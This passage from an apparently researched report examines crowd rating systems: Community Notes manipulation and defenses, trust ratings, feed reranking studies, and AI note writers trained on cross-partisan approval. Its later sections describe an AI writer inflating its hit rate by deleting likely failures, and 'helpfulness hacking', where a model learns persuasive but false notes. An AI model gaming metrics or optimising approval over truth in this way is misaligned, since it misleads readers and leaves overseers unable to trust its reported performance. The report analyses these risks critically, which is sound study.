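X could also make attacks harder through simpler measures, such as raising the threshold, requiring more ratings, checking identities more strictly or adding tests to keep out automated accounts. Selvam and colleagues advise against relying on these measures because they would slow down good notes or exclude legitimate contributors. Adding more political axes might not help either, since the algorithm could start measuring agreement between people who differ over tone or humor.

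### Giving reliable raters more weight

All the defenses so far leave the scoring formula as it is. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose to change it by giving each rater a weight $\rho_u$:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + \rho_u i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Every rater starts with a weight of 1. The weight rises if the rater's judgments, after the model adjusts them for generosity and viewpoint, tend to match the scores notes receive from all raters, and falls if they don't. A person who rates at random, or purely by party, gradually loses influence over note scores.

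Goyal and colleagues tested this on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election. The lowest 1% of raters received less than half the normal weight, and the highest 1% received at least 1.45 times the normal weight. On widely rated notes, the weighted model needed 26–40% fewer ratings to come equally close to its own later estimate. That would help with delays, but it doesn't show that the scores are more accurate, since a model can settle quickly on a wrong answer. In simulated data with known right answers, the weighted model came closer to those answers than the existing model did.

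They then simulated 100 groups of established raters who voted down well-supported notes from the other side. The squared change in the targeted notes' scores was 8–39% smaller than under the existing formula. This is a useful improvement, but the attacks still partly worked.

The weights also create new ways to game the system. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could rate honestly for a while to gain influence and then use it on a few targets. A large enough group could also shift the scores the model uses to judge everyone's reliability. The filter in Truong and colleagues' simulation failed in the same way.

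Rewarding agreement with the system's verdicts can also change the ratings honest people give. In September 2022, Twitter began basing contributors' right to write notes on how well their ratings matched the final verdicts. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint axis fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained were closer to the center on average. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between their political agreement with a note and their rating of it dropped from 0.79 to 0.53.

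Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity, in which people rate as they expect the majority to rate. If they are right, the rule weakens the independence that makes cross-camp agreement informative. The evidence is only suggestive, because Twitter changed owners that October and no comparable group was exempt from the rule. Less partisan rating is also a goal of the program, and these data don't show whether raters became fairer or more cautious.

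Their solution is to give more influence to people whose ratings deviate from the model's predictions by a steady amount, whether or not they agree with the majority. Goyal and colleagues object that the most predictable raters are often strict partisans. When they calculated such weights, raters with more extreme views received much higher ones. Goyal and colleagues' method avoids this problem, but a lone expert who spots an error gains weight only if other raters eventually agree. A platform without an outside standard of accuracy has to choose between these risks.

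### A rule under which support never hurts

Laprevotte's precedent rule fixes part of the monotonicity problem. It would publish a note whose ratings are at least as strong as those of five already published notes, adding up support and opposition separately for each camp instead of fitting a line. He proved that an additional favorable rating can never make a note lose its approval under this rule. A note must also be able to still qualify after one more opposing rating of the greatest possible strength.

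Even with the repair, critical ratings still count towards the number of people from each side who have considered a note, so a critical rating can occasionally help the note qualify. This is easier to defend than the effect in the present formula, because it is reasonable to want to hear from both sides first. The proof also assumes that each rater's viewpoint and generosity are fixed, so it offers no protection against someone who has built up a false history.

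If X published every note that passed either its main model or the precedent rule, attackers could suppress a note only by making it fail both. In Laprevotte's simulation, a single established account could then hide 5.6% of published notes instead of 24.4%. But a bad note would also have two chances to pass, so ten accounts could publish 48.0% of the pending notes they targeted, compared with 18.3% under the main model alone.

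He tested a stricter version that also requires a note to qualify without its strongest supporting rating. This reduces the share that five accounts could publish from 17.7% to 11.9%, which is still about three times the figure for the main model. It also loses almost half of the notes the rule would have added and most of the rule's speed advantage. X has not adopted either version, and a replay of old data can't show how attackers would adapt.

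### Whether openness helps attackers or defenders more

An attacker can use X's public code and ratings to reconstruct any account's viewpoint factor and predict how the algorithm will place a note. Selvam and colleagues estimate that this costs practically nothing, and they see no way to make it more expensive without giving up transparency. X releases ratings only after 48 hours, which helps a little because attackers have to predict the scores of new notes instead of looking them up.

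Defenders have gained more from this data so far. Researchers used it to discover synthetic consensus, and X put a defense in place before they published. The studies of hyperactive raters, conformity, rater weights and the precedent rule also depended on it. Without records of individual ratings, an outsider would find it very hard to show that five accounts had voted down 97% of the corrections on certain posts.

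Secrecy would also do little against suppression, the only kind of manipulation anyone has documented. Voting down a visible note requires no data and no knowledge of the formula. Secrecy would hinder synthetic consensus more, because faking a precise viewpoint is harder without seeing other people's ratings, though an attacker could still imitate partisans by guessing.

No one has reported a network like the British one on Meta's platforms or on TikTok, but Truong and colleagues point out that neither company gives outsiders the data needed to look for one.

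## Ratings of trust and accuracy as ranking signals

Bridging algorithms use patterns in people's ratings to infer what both sides accept. A platform could instead ask people which news sources they trust, or which articles they believe are accurate, and rank content by the answers. This costs less and is easier to explain, but people may trust a source that doesn't deserve it.

### Facebook's two questions

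Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in January 2018 that the company would use readers' trust to help decide which news sources to favor. Nieman Lab's *Crowdsourcing trusted news sources can work* (2018) reported that he thought leaving the decision to the community "would be most objective". The company's survey, which Nieman Lab's *Do you recognize the following websites* (2018) reproduces, had only two questions. It asked whether people recognized certain websites and how much they trusted each one, on a five-point scale from "not at all" to "entirely".

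Publishers mocked the survey for its simplicity. Adam Mosseri, who ran Facebook's News Feed, replied that the company would combine the answers with data on what people read. A source would count as broadly trusted if people with a wide range of reading habits trusted it, which is close to bridging. He said trust was a big signal, but only for publishers on which Facebook had data.

The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested whether such ratings could identify bad sources. They asked about 2,000 Americans, in two surveys, to rate 60 news sources. Some were mainstream outlets, some were "hyperpartisan" sites with misleading coverage of real events, and some were fake news sites that mostly invented their stories. MIT News' *Want to squelch fake news?* gives average ratings from one of the surveys, on a scale from 1 to 5:

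| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream outlets | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| Fox News | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Hyperpartisan sites | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Fake news sites | 1.9 | 1.7 |

In Pennycook and Rand's study, Republicans and Democrats disagreed about mainstream outlets, but both distrusted hyperpartisan and fake news sites. Republicans trusted MSNBC, a left-leaning channel, more than Breitbart, a hyperpartisan site on the right. When Pennycook and Rand weighted the two parties' ratings equally, every mainstream source except one scored higher than every hyperpartisan or fake one. The method is better at identifying the worst sources than the best, because the parties disagree most about well-known outlets.

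The two researchers objected to one part of Facebook's plan, which was to count only the ratings of people who knew a source. Rand told MIT News that the people who know fake news sites are mostly the people who like them. But counting everyone causes a different problem, because people distrust sources they have never heard of. Suppose that 1,000 people rate three sources, and that anyone who doesn't know a source gives it 1.2 on average:

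| | People who know it | Average rating among them | Average rating among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National newspaper | 900 | 3.0 | 2.82 |
| Fake news site | 50 | 3.4 | 1.31 |
| Honest local paper | 50 | 4.0 | 1.34 |

Under Facebook's rule, the fake site ranks above the national newspaper. If everyone's rating counts, the fake site drops to the bottom, but the honest local paper also drops.

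### Raters who know that their answers count

People who answer an academic survey have no reason to lie, but they might exaggerate their trust in sources on their own side if they knew that their answers would affect what others see. *Will the crowd game the algorithm?* (Epstein, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) tested this with 984 Americans. Each person rated 30 sources from a list of 89, ten from each of three types. The researchers told half of the participants that the overall results would be shared with Facebook, with the goal of helping highly trusted sites reach more users.

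Expecting to influence Facebook made no significant difference to how well people told mainstream sources from the rest. For 60 of the sources, the researchers also had trust ratings from professional fact-checkers. Those ratings correlated with the crowd's at 0.87 among people who were told nothing about Facebook and 0.88 among people who expected to influence it.

The announcement's one effect was to move Democrats' and Republicans' ratings of sources slightly further apart, which suggests that some people tried to game the ranking. Their efforts canceled out because both parties exaggerated by about the same amount and the researchers weighted the parties equally. If one party's supporters had exaggerated more, equal weighting would not have removed the bias.

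Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that people might take their influence more seriously if Facebook itself ran the survey. The participants also had little to gain, because each was one of hundreds and had no stake in any of the sites. But a real platform could choose its raters, as the researchers did. An attacker would then have to control a large share of the people invited, as with the ratings that X solicits for Community Notes.

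The experiment tested gaming by raters, but publishers have far more to gain from a high score, and they might be able to raise theirs by becoming better known. Mainstream sources scored 0.74 points higher than the others on the five-point scale, but only 0.34 points higher after Epstein and colleagues adjusted for whether each rater recognized the source. More than half of the advantage was therefore linked to recognition. This does not prove that recognition creates trust, since people may come to know a source because it is good. But if it does, a publisher could raise its rating by buying advertisements, without doing any more fact-checking.

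Epstein and colleagues suggest that a platform could either show raters sample articles before asking about trust, or ask them to judge the accuracy of individual articles without naming the publisher and average the results for each site. Both methods would help an honest but obscure newspaper and make advertising less useful for raising the score.

### Rating articles instead of sources

Even a reliable source sometimes publishes false stories, and a rating of the source can't identify them. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) therefore asked 1,128 Americans to rate the accuracy of individual articles. Facebook supplied 207 articles that its systems had picked out as candidates for fact-checking, many of them widely shared or likely to be false. This made the test harder and more realistic than if researchers had chosen the articles.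 Participants read only the headline and opening lines, while three professional fact-checkers researched each article in full.

The fact-checkers often disagreed. All three gave the same verdict on only 49% of the articles, and the average correlation between their accuracy ratings was 0.62. A politically balanced crowd of eight people who could see the publisher's name did about as well. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average rating, and with 22 people the correlation was 0.66. This comparison favors the crowd, because the fact-checkers' average is less noisy than any one fact-checker's ratings.

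Allen and colleagues also measured how often a crowd of 26 rated an article that most of the fact-checkers called true above one that most did not. The crowd did so 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% for articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed, and between 74% and 78% for the rest. The crowd's ratings would therefore give a platform only modest help with articles on which the fact-checkers disagreed.

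These results are good evidence that crowds can spot inaccurate articles written without the crowd in mind. If ratings affected ranking, writers would know that raters judge a story by its headline and first few lines and do no research. Making those lines plausible is much easier than making the story true. A platform could ask some raters to check the claims, which would make them harder to deceive, but it would lose much of the speed that makes crowds attractive.

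What a platform asks users also matters. Jason Burton and his colleagues compared several ways of ranking posts. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users*, personalized engagement ranking left participants with more polarized and less accurate beliefs than any other method, yet they rated those feeds as more "insightful". A platform that ranked content by how insightful people found it could therefore choose the feed that misinformed them most. Asking whether a particular claim is accurate at least directs people's attention to the right quality.

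### Trust buttons and written explanations

Likes reward people for posting what their audience enjoys, whether or not it is true. *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms* (Globig, Holtz and colleagues, 2023) tested whether "trust" and "distrust" buttons would reward accuracy instead, in six experiments with 951 participants on simulated platforms.

The first asked 106 people to react to 100 news posts, half of them false. People could press any combination of four buttons, or none. The averages that the researchers report imply roughly these rates of use:

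| Button | Share of true posts | Share of false posts |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 33% | 23% |
| Distrust | 26% | 42% |
| Like | 22% | 16% |
| Dislike | 22% | 25% |

The new "trust" and "distrust" buttons separated true posts from false ones better than the old buttons did, mostly because of "distrust". But people still pressed "trust" on almost a quarter of false posts. A false post that is only somewhat more persuasive than average could get as much trust as a typical true one.

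In the second experiment, 288 other people chose which of the same posts to share and then saw how many users had reacted with one of the four buttons. The percentage of true posts that people shared exceeded the percentage of false posts by 18 points among those who saw trust or distrust counts, and by between 8 and 9 points among those who saw likes, dislikes, or no reactions. A third experiment used only posts that Democrats and Republicans had trusted at similar rates. The difference was 10 points among people who saw both trust and distrust counts, and 4 points among those who saw likes and dislikes. People who saw trust and distrust counts also shared more posts overall.

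This is encouraging because the reward improved people's behavior rather than just raising a number. Their beliefs also became more accurate in three of the four experiments that measured them. But the setting left almost no room for gaming. Participants could share or skip posts, but they couldn't write their own, rewrite a headline to sound more credible, or recruit friends to press "trust". Globig and colleagues also replayed the reaction counts from the first experiment, which participants believed were live, so sharers could not have changed how many people trusted a post.

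Trust can also depend on how a platform presents a correction. In *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*, Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, half of them misleading. One group saw no corrections. On each misleading post, the others saw either a short warning from expert fact-checkers, a similar warning from community fact-checkers, or a real Community Note that explained what was wrong. On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust was 59 for the expert warnings, 57 for the community warnings and 63 for the notes.

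So people trusted notes more because the notes gave reasons, not because they trusted the community more than the experts. This advantage held for supporters of both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, though it was smallest, at 2.3 points, when Trump supporters read a note on a post that favored their side.

An explanation gives readers something they can check, the kind of usable evidence O'Neill wanted institutions to offer. But X's raters had already found every note in the experiment helpful. Drolsbach and colleagues did not test whether a fluent explanation would also lead readers to trust a note that was wrong. If it would, rewarding notes for the trust they earn would encourage fluent explanations of false claims as well as true ones.

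Presentation can raise trust even when the text stays the same. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024) reports that putting constructive and curious comments first also increased perceived trustworthiness. Readers' reaction may have been reasonable, since a thoughtful discussion is some evidence of a serious audience. But a news site could also raise its trust rating just by reordering its comments.

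### What years of incentives do to ratings

Online marketplaces have relied on ratings for much longer than news feeds have, and sellers' incomes depend on them. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found in *Reputation Inflation* that buyers' average ratings of sellers had risen substantially over time in all five marketplaces they studied. An earlier draft of the paper attributed some of the increase to more satisfied customers and at least 35–45% of it to buyers' lower standards.

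In their explanation, ratings can rise without anyone cheating. A rater who gives a bad rating may face complaints or feel guilty about harming someone's livelihood. Whether a rating counts as bad depends on what future customers will infer from it. If most freelancers on a site have five stars, a four is in effect a complaint, so a fairly satisfied client gives five. That raises the average, and the next client has even more reason to give five.

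The researchers used a new feedback system to test this account. Raters were candid while their feedback was private, but scores began to rise when the feedback suddenly became public.

If every rating rose by the same amount, the order of sellers would stay the same, but ratings on a five-star scale can't go above five. Suppose three freelancers deserve three, four and five stars, and clients add a star wherever they can. The scores become four, five and five, and nobody can tell the best freelancer from the second best from their scores.

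The same pressure could affect trust buttons. Pressing "distrust" on a stranger's post in an experiment has no social consequences, but pressing it on a friend's post is a public rebuke. Private surveys, like those Pennycook and Rand used, avoid this problem. A platform that wants honest ratings therefore has a reason to keep individual answers private, even though that makes it harder for outsiders to do the kind of audits that exposed manipulation on Community Notes.

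Inflated ratings can still be useful. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) built a model of how buyers rate sellers and fitted it to eBay data. In the model, 25 transactions are enough to identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time. This estimate is plausible because an eBay buyer finds out whether the parcel arrived and contained what the seller had promised. Someone who reads a false news story may never find out that it was false. Marketplace ratings are therefore likely to hold up better than news ratings under the same pressure.

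Governments have also made trust a target. In 2009, the UK government replaced its national targets for police forces in England and Wales with a single target of increasing public confidence that the police and local councils were dealing with local crime and antisocial behavior. A new government abolished it in 2010.

The target had a sensible aim. Earlier targets had used counts, such as arrests and recorded crimes, that officers could raise or lower without making anyone safer, whereas a force could not record the public's opinion itself. But a force could increase confidence either by solving the problems residents cared about or by publicizing its work more effectively, and both counted equally in the survey. The target also required more trust everywhere, even where residents had good reason to distrust their local force. It ended too soon to show which approach most forces would have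 taken, and confidence could also have changed for reasons unrelated to police work.

### Experiments that rerank real feeds

Showing people trust scores may do little to change what they read. In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) added labels rating the credibility of news sources to people's social feeds and search results. After three weeks, they detected no average change in how much news people read from low-quality sources. Reranking has a more direct effect because it changes what people see even if they ignore the labels.

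Researchers can now rerank real feeds without a platform's permission, using a browser extension that reorders posts before they appear. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X in the summer of 2024 and reported the results in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party and support for partisan violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four of them. The experiment lasted ten days, with the first three used only for comparison, and 1,256 people completed it.

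On a 0-to-100 scale, people who saw fewer of the flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more of them felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers compare each effect to about three years of change in American attitudes, but they did not test whether the effects lasted. Reranking had no significant effect on how much people used X or how often they liked and shared posts.

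Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a much larger and longer test around the 2024 US presidential election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five new ranking methods, which operated on Facebook, Reddit and X together for six months:

| Method | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that software scored as compassionate, curious or well reasoned |
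| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Added posts in which liberals or conservatives took positions people would not expect of them |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties would value |
| Add News | Added stories from 95 credible news sources with varied politics |

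Taken together, the five methods reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a person in the middle of the sample past about 1% of the others. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell by 0.37 and 0.2 minutes a day, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. People also reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms.

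This result is commercially encouraging for alternative ranking, since a small reduction in hostility towards political opponents did not require a large loss of activity. It is much weaker evidence about truth. The five methods together had no detectable effect on people's knowledge of the news, and neither this study nor the one by Piccardi and colleagues measured whether feeds became more accurate.

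### Why short trials cannot test gaming

Stray and colleagues think their results would last. They argue that users take about three months to adjust to a change in a platform, and the experiment ran longer than that. This is a reasonable argument about readers, but it doesn't apply to the people who write the posts. They had nothing to adjust to, because a few thousand people using a browser extension on desktop computers are too small a part of any politician's or publisher's audience to affect what gets posted.

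The researchers expect that a platform-wide change would reduce polarization further, partly because creators would have an incentive to write less divisive posts. That could happen if writing a compassionate and well-reasoned post is the easiest way to score well. But their software scored text, so a publisher could ask a chatbot to rewrite a misleading post in a curious and compassionate tone, and the post would rise in the feed with its false claim intact. Nobody in the experiment had a reason to try this, so the results can't show which response would be more common.

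A six-month trial is long for this research, but a longer one would have the same problem if creators still gained nothing from a higher score. A better test would randomly assign publishers, rather than readers, to groups. A platform could tell half of several hundred small news sites that readers' trust ratings would affect their ranking for the next two years, and keep the old rules for the other half. Fact-checkers would check a sample of each site's claims before and after the two years, without knowing which group the site was in. If ratings rose in the first group but errors did not fall any faster than in the second, the sites would have learned to raise their ratings in ways that did not improve their accuracy.

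In such a trial, the two groups would compete for the same readers, so a gain for one could be a loss for the other. Sites might behave well only while they knew that fact-checkers were watching. The trial would need a platform's cooperation, because a browser extension cannot change how many readers a publisher reaches.

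## AI systems trained to win agreement across political camps

The AI programs that write notes on X benefit from a higher score, unlike the publishers in those experiments. X's engineers built the most successful one, the Community Writer, which wrote about half of the notes X displayed in June 2026.

### How the Community Writer works

X has let AI programs propose notes since September 2025, though only people can rate them. Miller and colleagues, the engineers who develop the Community Writer, describe four stages:

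1. **Choosing posts.** X supplies feeds of posts that users have flagged or questioned. The largest feed contains about 24,000 posts a day. A model predicts which posts will receive a Helpful note from any writer, and the program drops most of the others. It kept 17% of the largest feed.
2. **Drafting.** Two versions of Grok, X's language model, research the post and write up to three drafts each. One is a standard model with detailed instructions. The other had extra training on Community Notes data to learn what raters find helpful. A small classifier then picks each version's best draft, favoring notes that address the claim without giving an opinion.
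3. **Filtering.** Another customized Grok model predicts whether raters will find the draft helpful. A second filter compares it with the program's 100 latest successes and 100 latest failures, and a third checks the cited sources against any images in the post.
4. **Deleting.** Once a submitted note has three ratings, a statistical model starts to predict its fate, using counts of ratings from the left, center and right. The program deletes notes that are unlikely to succeed.

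In June 2026, the program produced about 240,000 draft notes and submitted about 40,000 of them, of which about 3,600 reached Helpful status. The filters therefore stopped about five in six drafts, and raters approved about one in eleven of the rest.

This selectiveness saves volunteers' time. The program wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that became Helpful, but its notes received only 22% of all ratings. Of the ratings on its notes, 29% went to ones that became Helpful, compared with 17% for notes by X's top writers.

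X also limits how many notes an AI writer can submit each day. The limit depends on its hit rate,

$$h = \frac{H - N}{T},$$

where $H$ is the number of its recent notes rated helpful, $N$ the number rated not helpful and $T$ the total. Leaving aside special rules for new writers and sudden changes, the formula gives these limits:

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day | Helpful notes minus unhelpful ones, per day |
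|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 |
| 15% | 200 | 30 |
| 20% or more | 500 | 100 |

An AI writer's daily quota of notes rises with its hit rate, which is the percentage of its notes rated helpful minus the percentage rated not helpful. An AI writer that doubles its hit rate from 10% to 20% can submit ten times as many notes and gain twenty times as many net successes. Human writers have no such quota. Among their notes with enough ratings to judge, 10.4% are rated helpful and 9.0% not helpful, a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with that hit rate could submit only about five notes a day.

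A program can raise its hit rate by deleting notes, without writing better ones. Suppose it submits 100 notes, of which raters find 15 helpful and 10 not helpful. Its hit rate is 5%, so it may submit 15 notes a day. If it deletes the ten failures before raters reach a verdict, they still count in the total but are no longer subtracted from the helpful notes. The hit rate triples to 15%, and the limit rises to 200 notes a day. Deletion also helps raters, who no longer waste time on the bad notes.

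### What the program learns to leave out

The model that chooses posts learns from past verdicts, so it predicts whether the two camps will agree on a note rather than whether the post is false. If a false post never received a Helpful note because the camps disagreed, it has the same label in the training data as an accurate post that needed no correction. The false posts about Spencer Pratt's votes in Los Angeles would be labeled as posts to skip.

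The quota adds to this pressure. Andreou and Sirivianos found success rates of 27.2% for notes about scams and 6.7% for notes about immigration. An AI writer with those rates and no notes rated unhelpful would be able to submit 500 notes a day about scams but only 26 about immigration, even if every note was true. A developer who wants to publish as many Helpful notes as possible should therefore choose scams.

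The program also skips some posts on which people agree. The largest feed contained 73.4% of the posts that had a Helpful note by a human writer, but only 55.8% remained after the model made its selection, so it dropped about a quarter of the posts in the feed on which a successful note was possible. Nobody can make the same calculation for false posts on which no note could win agreement, because the ratings do not identify them.

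There is some evidence that AI writers do well on divisive subjects. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, covers 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts between September 2025 and March 2026. On political posts, 15.8% of AI notes reached Helpful status, compared with 5.7% of human notes. On war and conflict, the figures were 13.2% and 7.1%. Neutral wording probably wins some agreement that human writers miss. But the AI writers may also have chosen the political posts on which agreement was easiest, since the comparison was not limited to posts that both kinds of writer addressed.

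*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes an independent AI note writer that did choose election rumors and had a harder time. The program looks for requests for notes about US elections and drafts corrections, which DiResta approves before submission. Many state and local government websites block automated visitors, and election officials often respond to rumors on Facebook or X, where the program can't always read the response. When it can't read an official source, it has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to report the same facts, and even then raters may not agree on the note.

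Some of what approval pressure removes is not valuable. In Purnell's data, 50.6% of the "not helpful" ratings on AI notes included the complaint that the post needed no note, 8.2 percentage points more than for human notes. Some AI writers had corrected jokes as if they were serious claims. One identified the origin of a meme character but failed to recognize that the post was making a pop-culture reference. These notes were often accurate, but a program that learns from ratings to stop writing them has improved.

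### Whether anyone has checked the notes for accuracy

Miller and colleagues report ratings, views and speed but do not check the program's notes for accuracy. They cite Allen, Ayers and colleagues' study of COVID-19 vaccine notes, but people wrote those notes years before X allowed AI writers, and no program had selected them from thousands of drafts for their likely appeal.

The closest test so far involved a different program. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built their own AI writer, submitted 1,614 of its notes over three months, and compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. Raters on the left, right and center all gave the AI notes a higher share of "helpful" ratings, though the difference was smallest on the right. The preference was modest. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the two ratings matched 71%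 of the time, and the AI note was rated higher in 54% of the remaining cases.

Raters can also say why they liked or disliked a note. Li and Bakker compared these reasons on posts that had both kinds of note:

| Reason given | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |
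| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |

The first two rows are shares of favorable or mixed ratings, and the others are shares of unfavorable or mixed ones. People who criticized a note were about as likely to call it incorrect whether an AI program or a person had written it. AI notes drew a smaller share of critical ratings, so raters called them incorrect somewhat less often overall. AI notes had the clearest advantages in tone and sourcing. Their sources scored 3.48 out of 5 for factual reporting on independent ratings of news sites, compared with 3.21 for human notes. A good source makes an accurate note more likely, though a note can still misstate what its source says.

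Raters are not fact-checkers, and early AI notes contained plain errors. The Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a draft note that misdated a video of the crowd at the October 2025 "No Kings" protest in Boston to 2017. Raters never approved the note, but a screenshot of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz used it in a post that he later deleted. Another AI note seemed not to account for Donald Trump's second term as president, and raters rejected that one too. These cases show that raters catch some errors, but not how many they miss.

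None of these studies had fact-checkers grade a random sample of the Community Writer's notes. To show whether the program's selection favors accuracy, the sample would have to include the drafts it filtered out and the notes it deleted, just as a sample of notes by people would have to include discarded ones.

### Whether people still decide

X defends AI writers by saying that people still have the final say. The Community Writer uses the same public interface as its competitors, its code is open, and its notes go through the same scoring as everyone else's. Keith Coleman, who leads Community Notes, told the news site Indicator in May 2026 that people "clearly value notes from AI writers", citing the growing number of these notes on X. That growth is weak evidence when developers have tuned the writer to increase it. But most of the program's notes never get enough approval to appear, often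 because too few people rate them, so X still depends on raters.

In May, eight AI accounts were writing half of all visible notes, and Indicator thought that hobbyists and researchers ran the accounts. In June, Purnell also assumed that small operators, often individuals, ran the most productive AI writers, and he argued that state AI laws would burden these operators. He also warned that a few unknown operators could come to control much of what users see.

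The operator turned out to be X. DiResta and two Indicator journalists report in *Briefing* (2026) that six accounts running the Community Writer produced more than 90% of AI notes in September, and 55% of all Helpful notes. They argue that X has now taken back much of the power it had given users through Community Notes.

They also question whether the program won because its notes were better. Counting deleted notes, about 9% of its notes reach Helpful status, which is similar to other leading AI writers and worse than some prolific human ones. X's advantages are that it can afford hundreds of thousands of drafts and that its engineers can use Grok and search posts on X for free, while outsiders must pay for both. Purnell reports a much higher success rate for AI writers, 88.8% compared with 68.5% for people, but he counted only notes with a final verdict. That excludes most notes, and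 a writer can raise the rate by deleting weak notes early.

Both sides are partly right, because raters must approve a note before X publishes it, but they can only approve notes that a person or an AI has proposed. Human writers still fill some of the gaps. Purnell found that the number of human notes stayed fairly stable while AI notes multiplied, and 30% of posts with a Helpful note had no AI proposal. Another 42% had only AI proposals. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write their own, but some may never have considered writing one. If human writers eventually lose interest, the Community Writer's choice of posts will largely determine what X corrects.

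In *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, 29 professional fact-checkers told interviewers that AI note writers could support their work but not replace it.

### Reinforcement learning from community feedback

Three of the engineers behind the Community Writer had earlier helped propose a more direct way to train on agreement. Li, De and colleagues (2025) call it reinforcement learning from community feedback in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. Ordinary RLHF often relies on comparisons from a small group of raters. Their version would instead train a reward model to predict how different types of Community Notes raters would rate a draft. It would then use the bridging formula to estimate the note intercept from those predicted ratings, and reward the language model with that estimate.

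The method can give feedback on any number of drafts without asking volunteers. The Community Writer follows the same general idea, using a Grok model specially trained based on what people previously found helpful.

Li and colleagues acknowledge the risks. A model could learn to write persuasive, apparently neutral notes that are wrong, which they call "helpfulness hacking". Better models could make this worse, because they can assemble respectable-looking evidence for almost any claim. Training could also make notes more uniform, as models settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. This would be worse for readers and might discourage people who write more distinctively.

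They propose countering uniformity by rewarding novelty as well as predicted approval. A model would get extra reward for an unusual style, a new way of framing the issue or a different line of research, and it could learn from human examples. Miller and colleagues describe no such reward in the Community Writer. One of its filters rejects drafts that repeat specific past mistakes, which avoids bad notes but doesn't encourage new kinds of good ones.

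A novelty bonus would not make notes more accurate, because a false note can be original too. It could also make the reward less reliable, because a reward model predicts best for notes like those in its training data and the bonus pushes the writer towards notes unlike them. Gao and colleagues saw predicted and actual quality diverge in this situation. Human raters would still judge the finished notes, so a developer could compare predictions with real ratings and retrain the model. Retraining would correct the model's mistakes about what people approve, but not mistakes that the raters share.

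Helping raters check notes, as Li and colleagues suggest, is a better way to address inaccuracy. For example, one AI model could attack a note's sources and logic while another defended them, and the rater would judge the exchange. If this works, errors will lose a writer more approval than they do now, so accuracy will become a better way to win it.

### The Habermas Machine

Training AI on agreement predates AI note writing. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Michiel Bakker and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind asked people in small groups for written opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A language model with 70 billion parameters drafted statements that the whole group might accept, and participants rated how much they agreed with each one and how good it was. The researchers used these ratings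 to train a reward model that predicted each person's preferences, and the system chose the statement predicted to appeal most to the group.

More than 70% of the time, participants preferred the system's statements to those of a model that had only received instructions. They also preferred them to the best human-written opinions more than 65% of the time, although the people who wrote those opinions had been stating their own views, not seeking a compromise. The researchers also secretly left some members' opinions out when generating a statement, and those members were more likely to disagree with it, so the system was responding to what people had written and not just producing pleasant generalities.

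Its successor was the Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that fair discussion could produce legitimate agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented it in 2024 in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Participants wrote opinions, the system drafted several group statements, and a reward model predicted how each person would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose one statement. The participants then criticized that statement, and the system revised it.

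The studies involved 5,734 participants. People preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's about 56% of the time, and found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views tended to be closer together after the process. Results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the UK population.

The human mediators were fellow participants rather than professionals, so the comparison does not show that the machine would beat an experienced mediator. Critics also thought people who exchange text with a machine miss the chance to hear one another and develop sympathy. More seriously, the system did not check facts, as its developers acknowledged, so a group's statement could repeat a falsehood that all its members believed.

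Researchers have since tried to make such systems fairer and to use them for other purposes. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) tests whether a language model can stand in for a participant. Using data from 42 people who had written about abortion, it compares the probability the model assigns to a statement, given a person's opinion, with that person's own rating of the statement. If the two match well, a program can search for a fair compromise word by word without asking anyone to rate it. But the program would then be optimizing predicted consent, which carries the same dangers as optimizing any other reward model.

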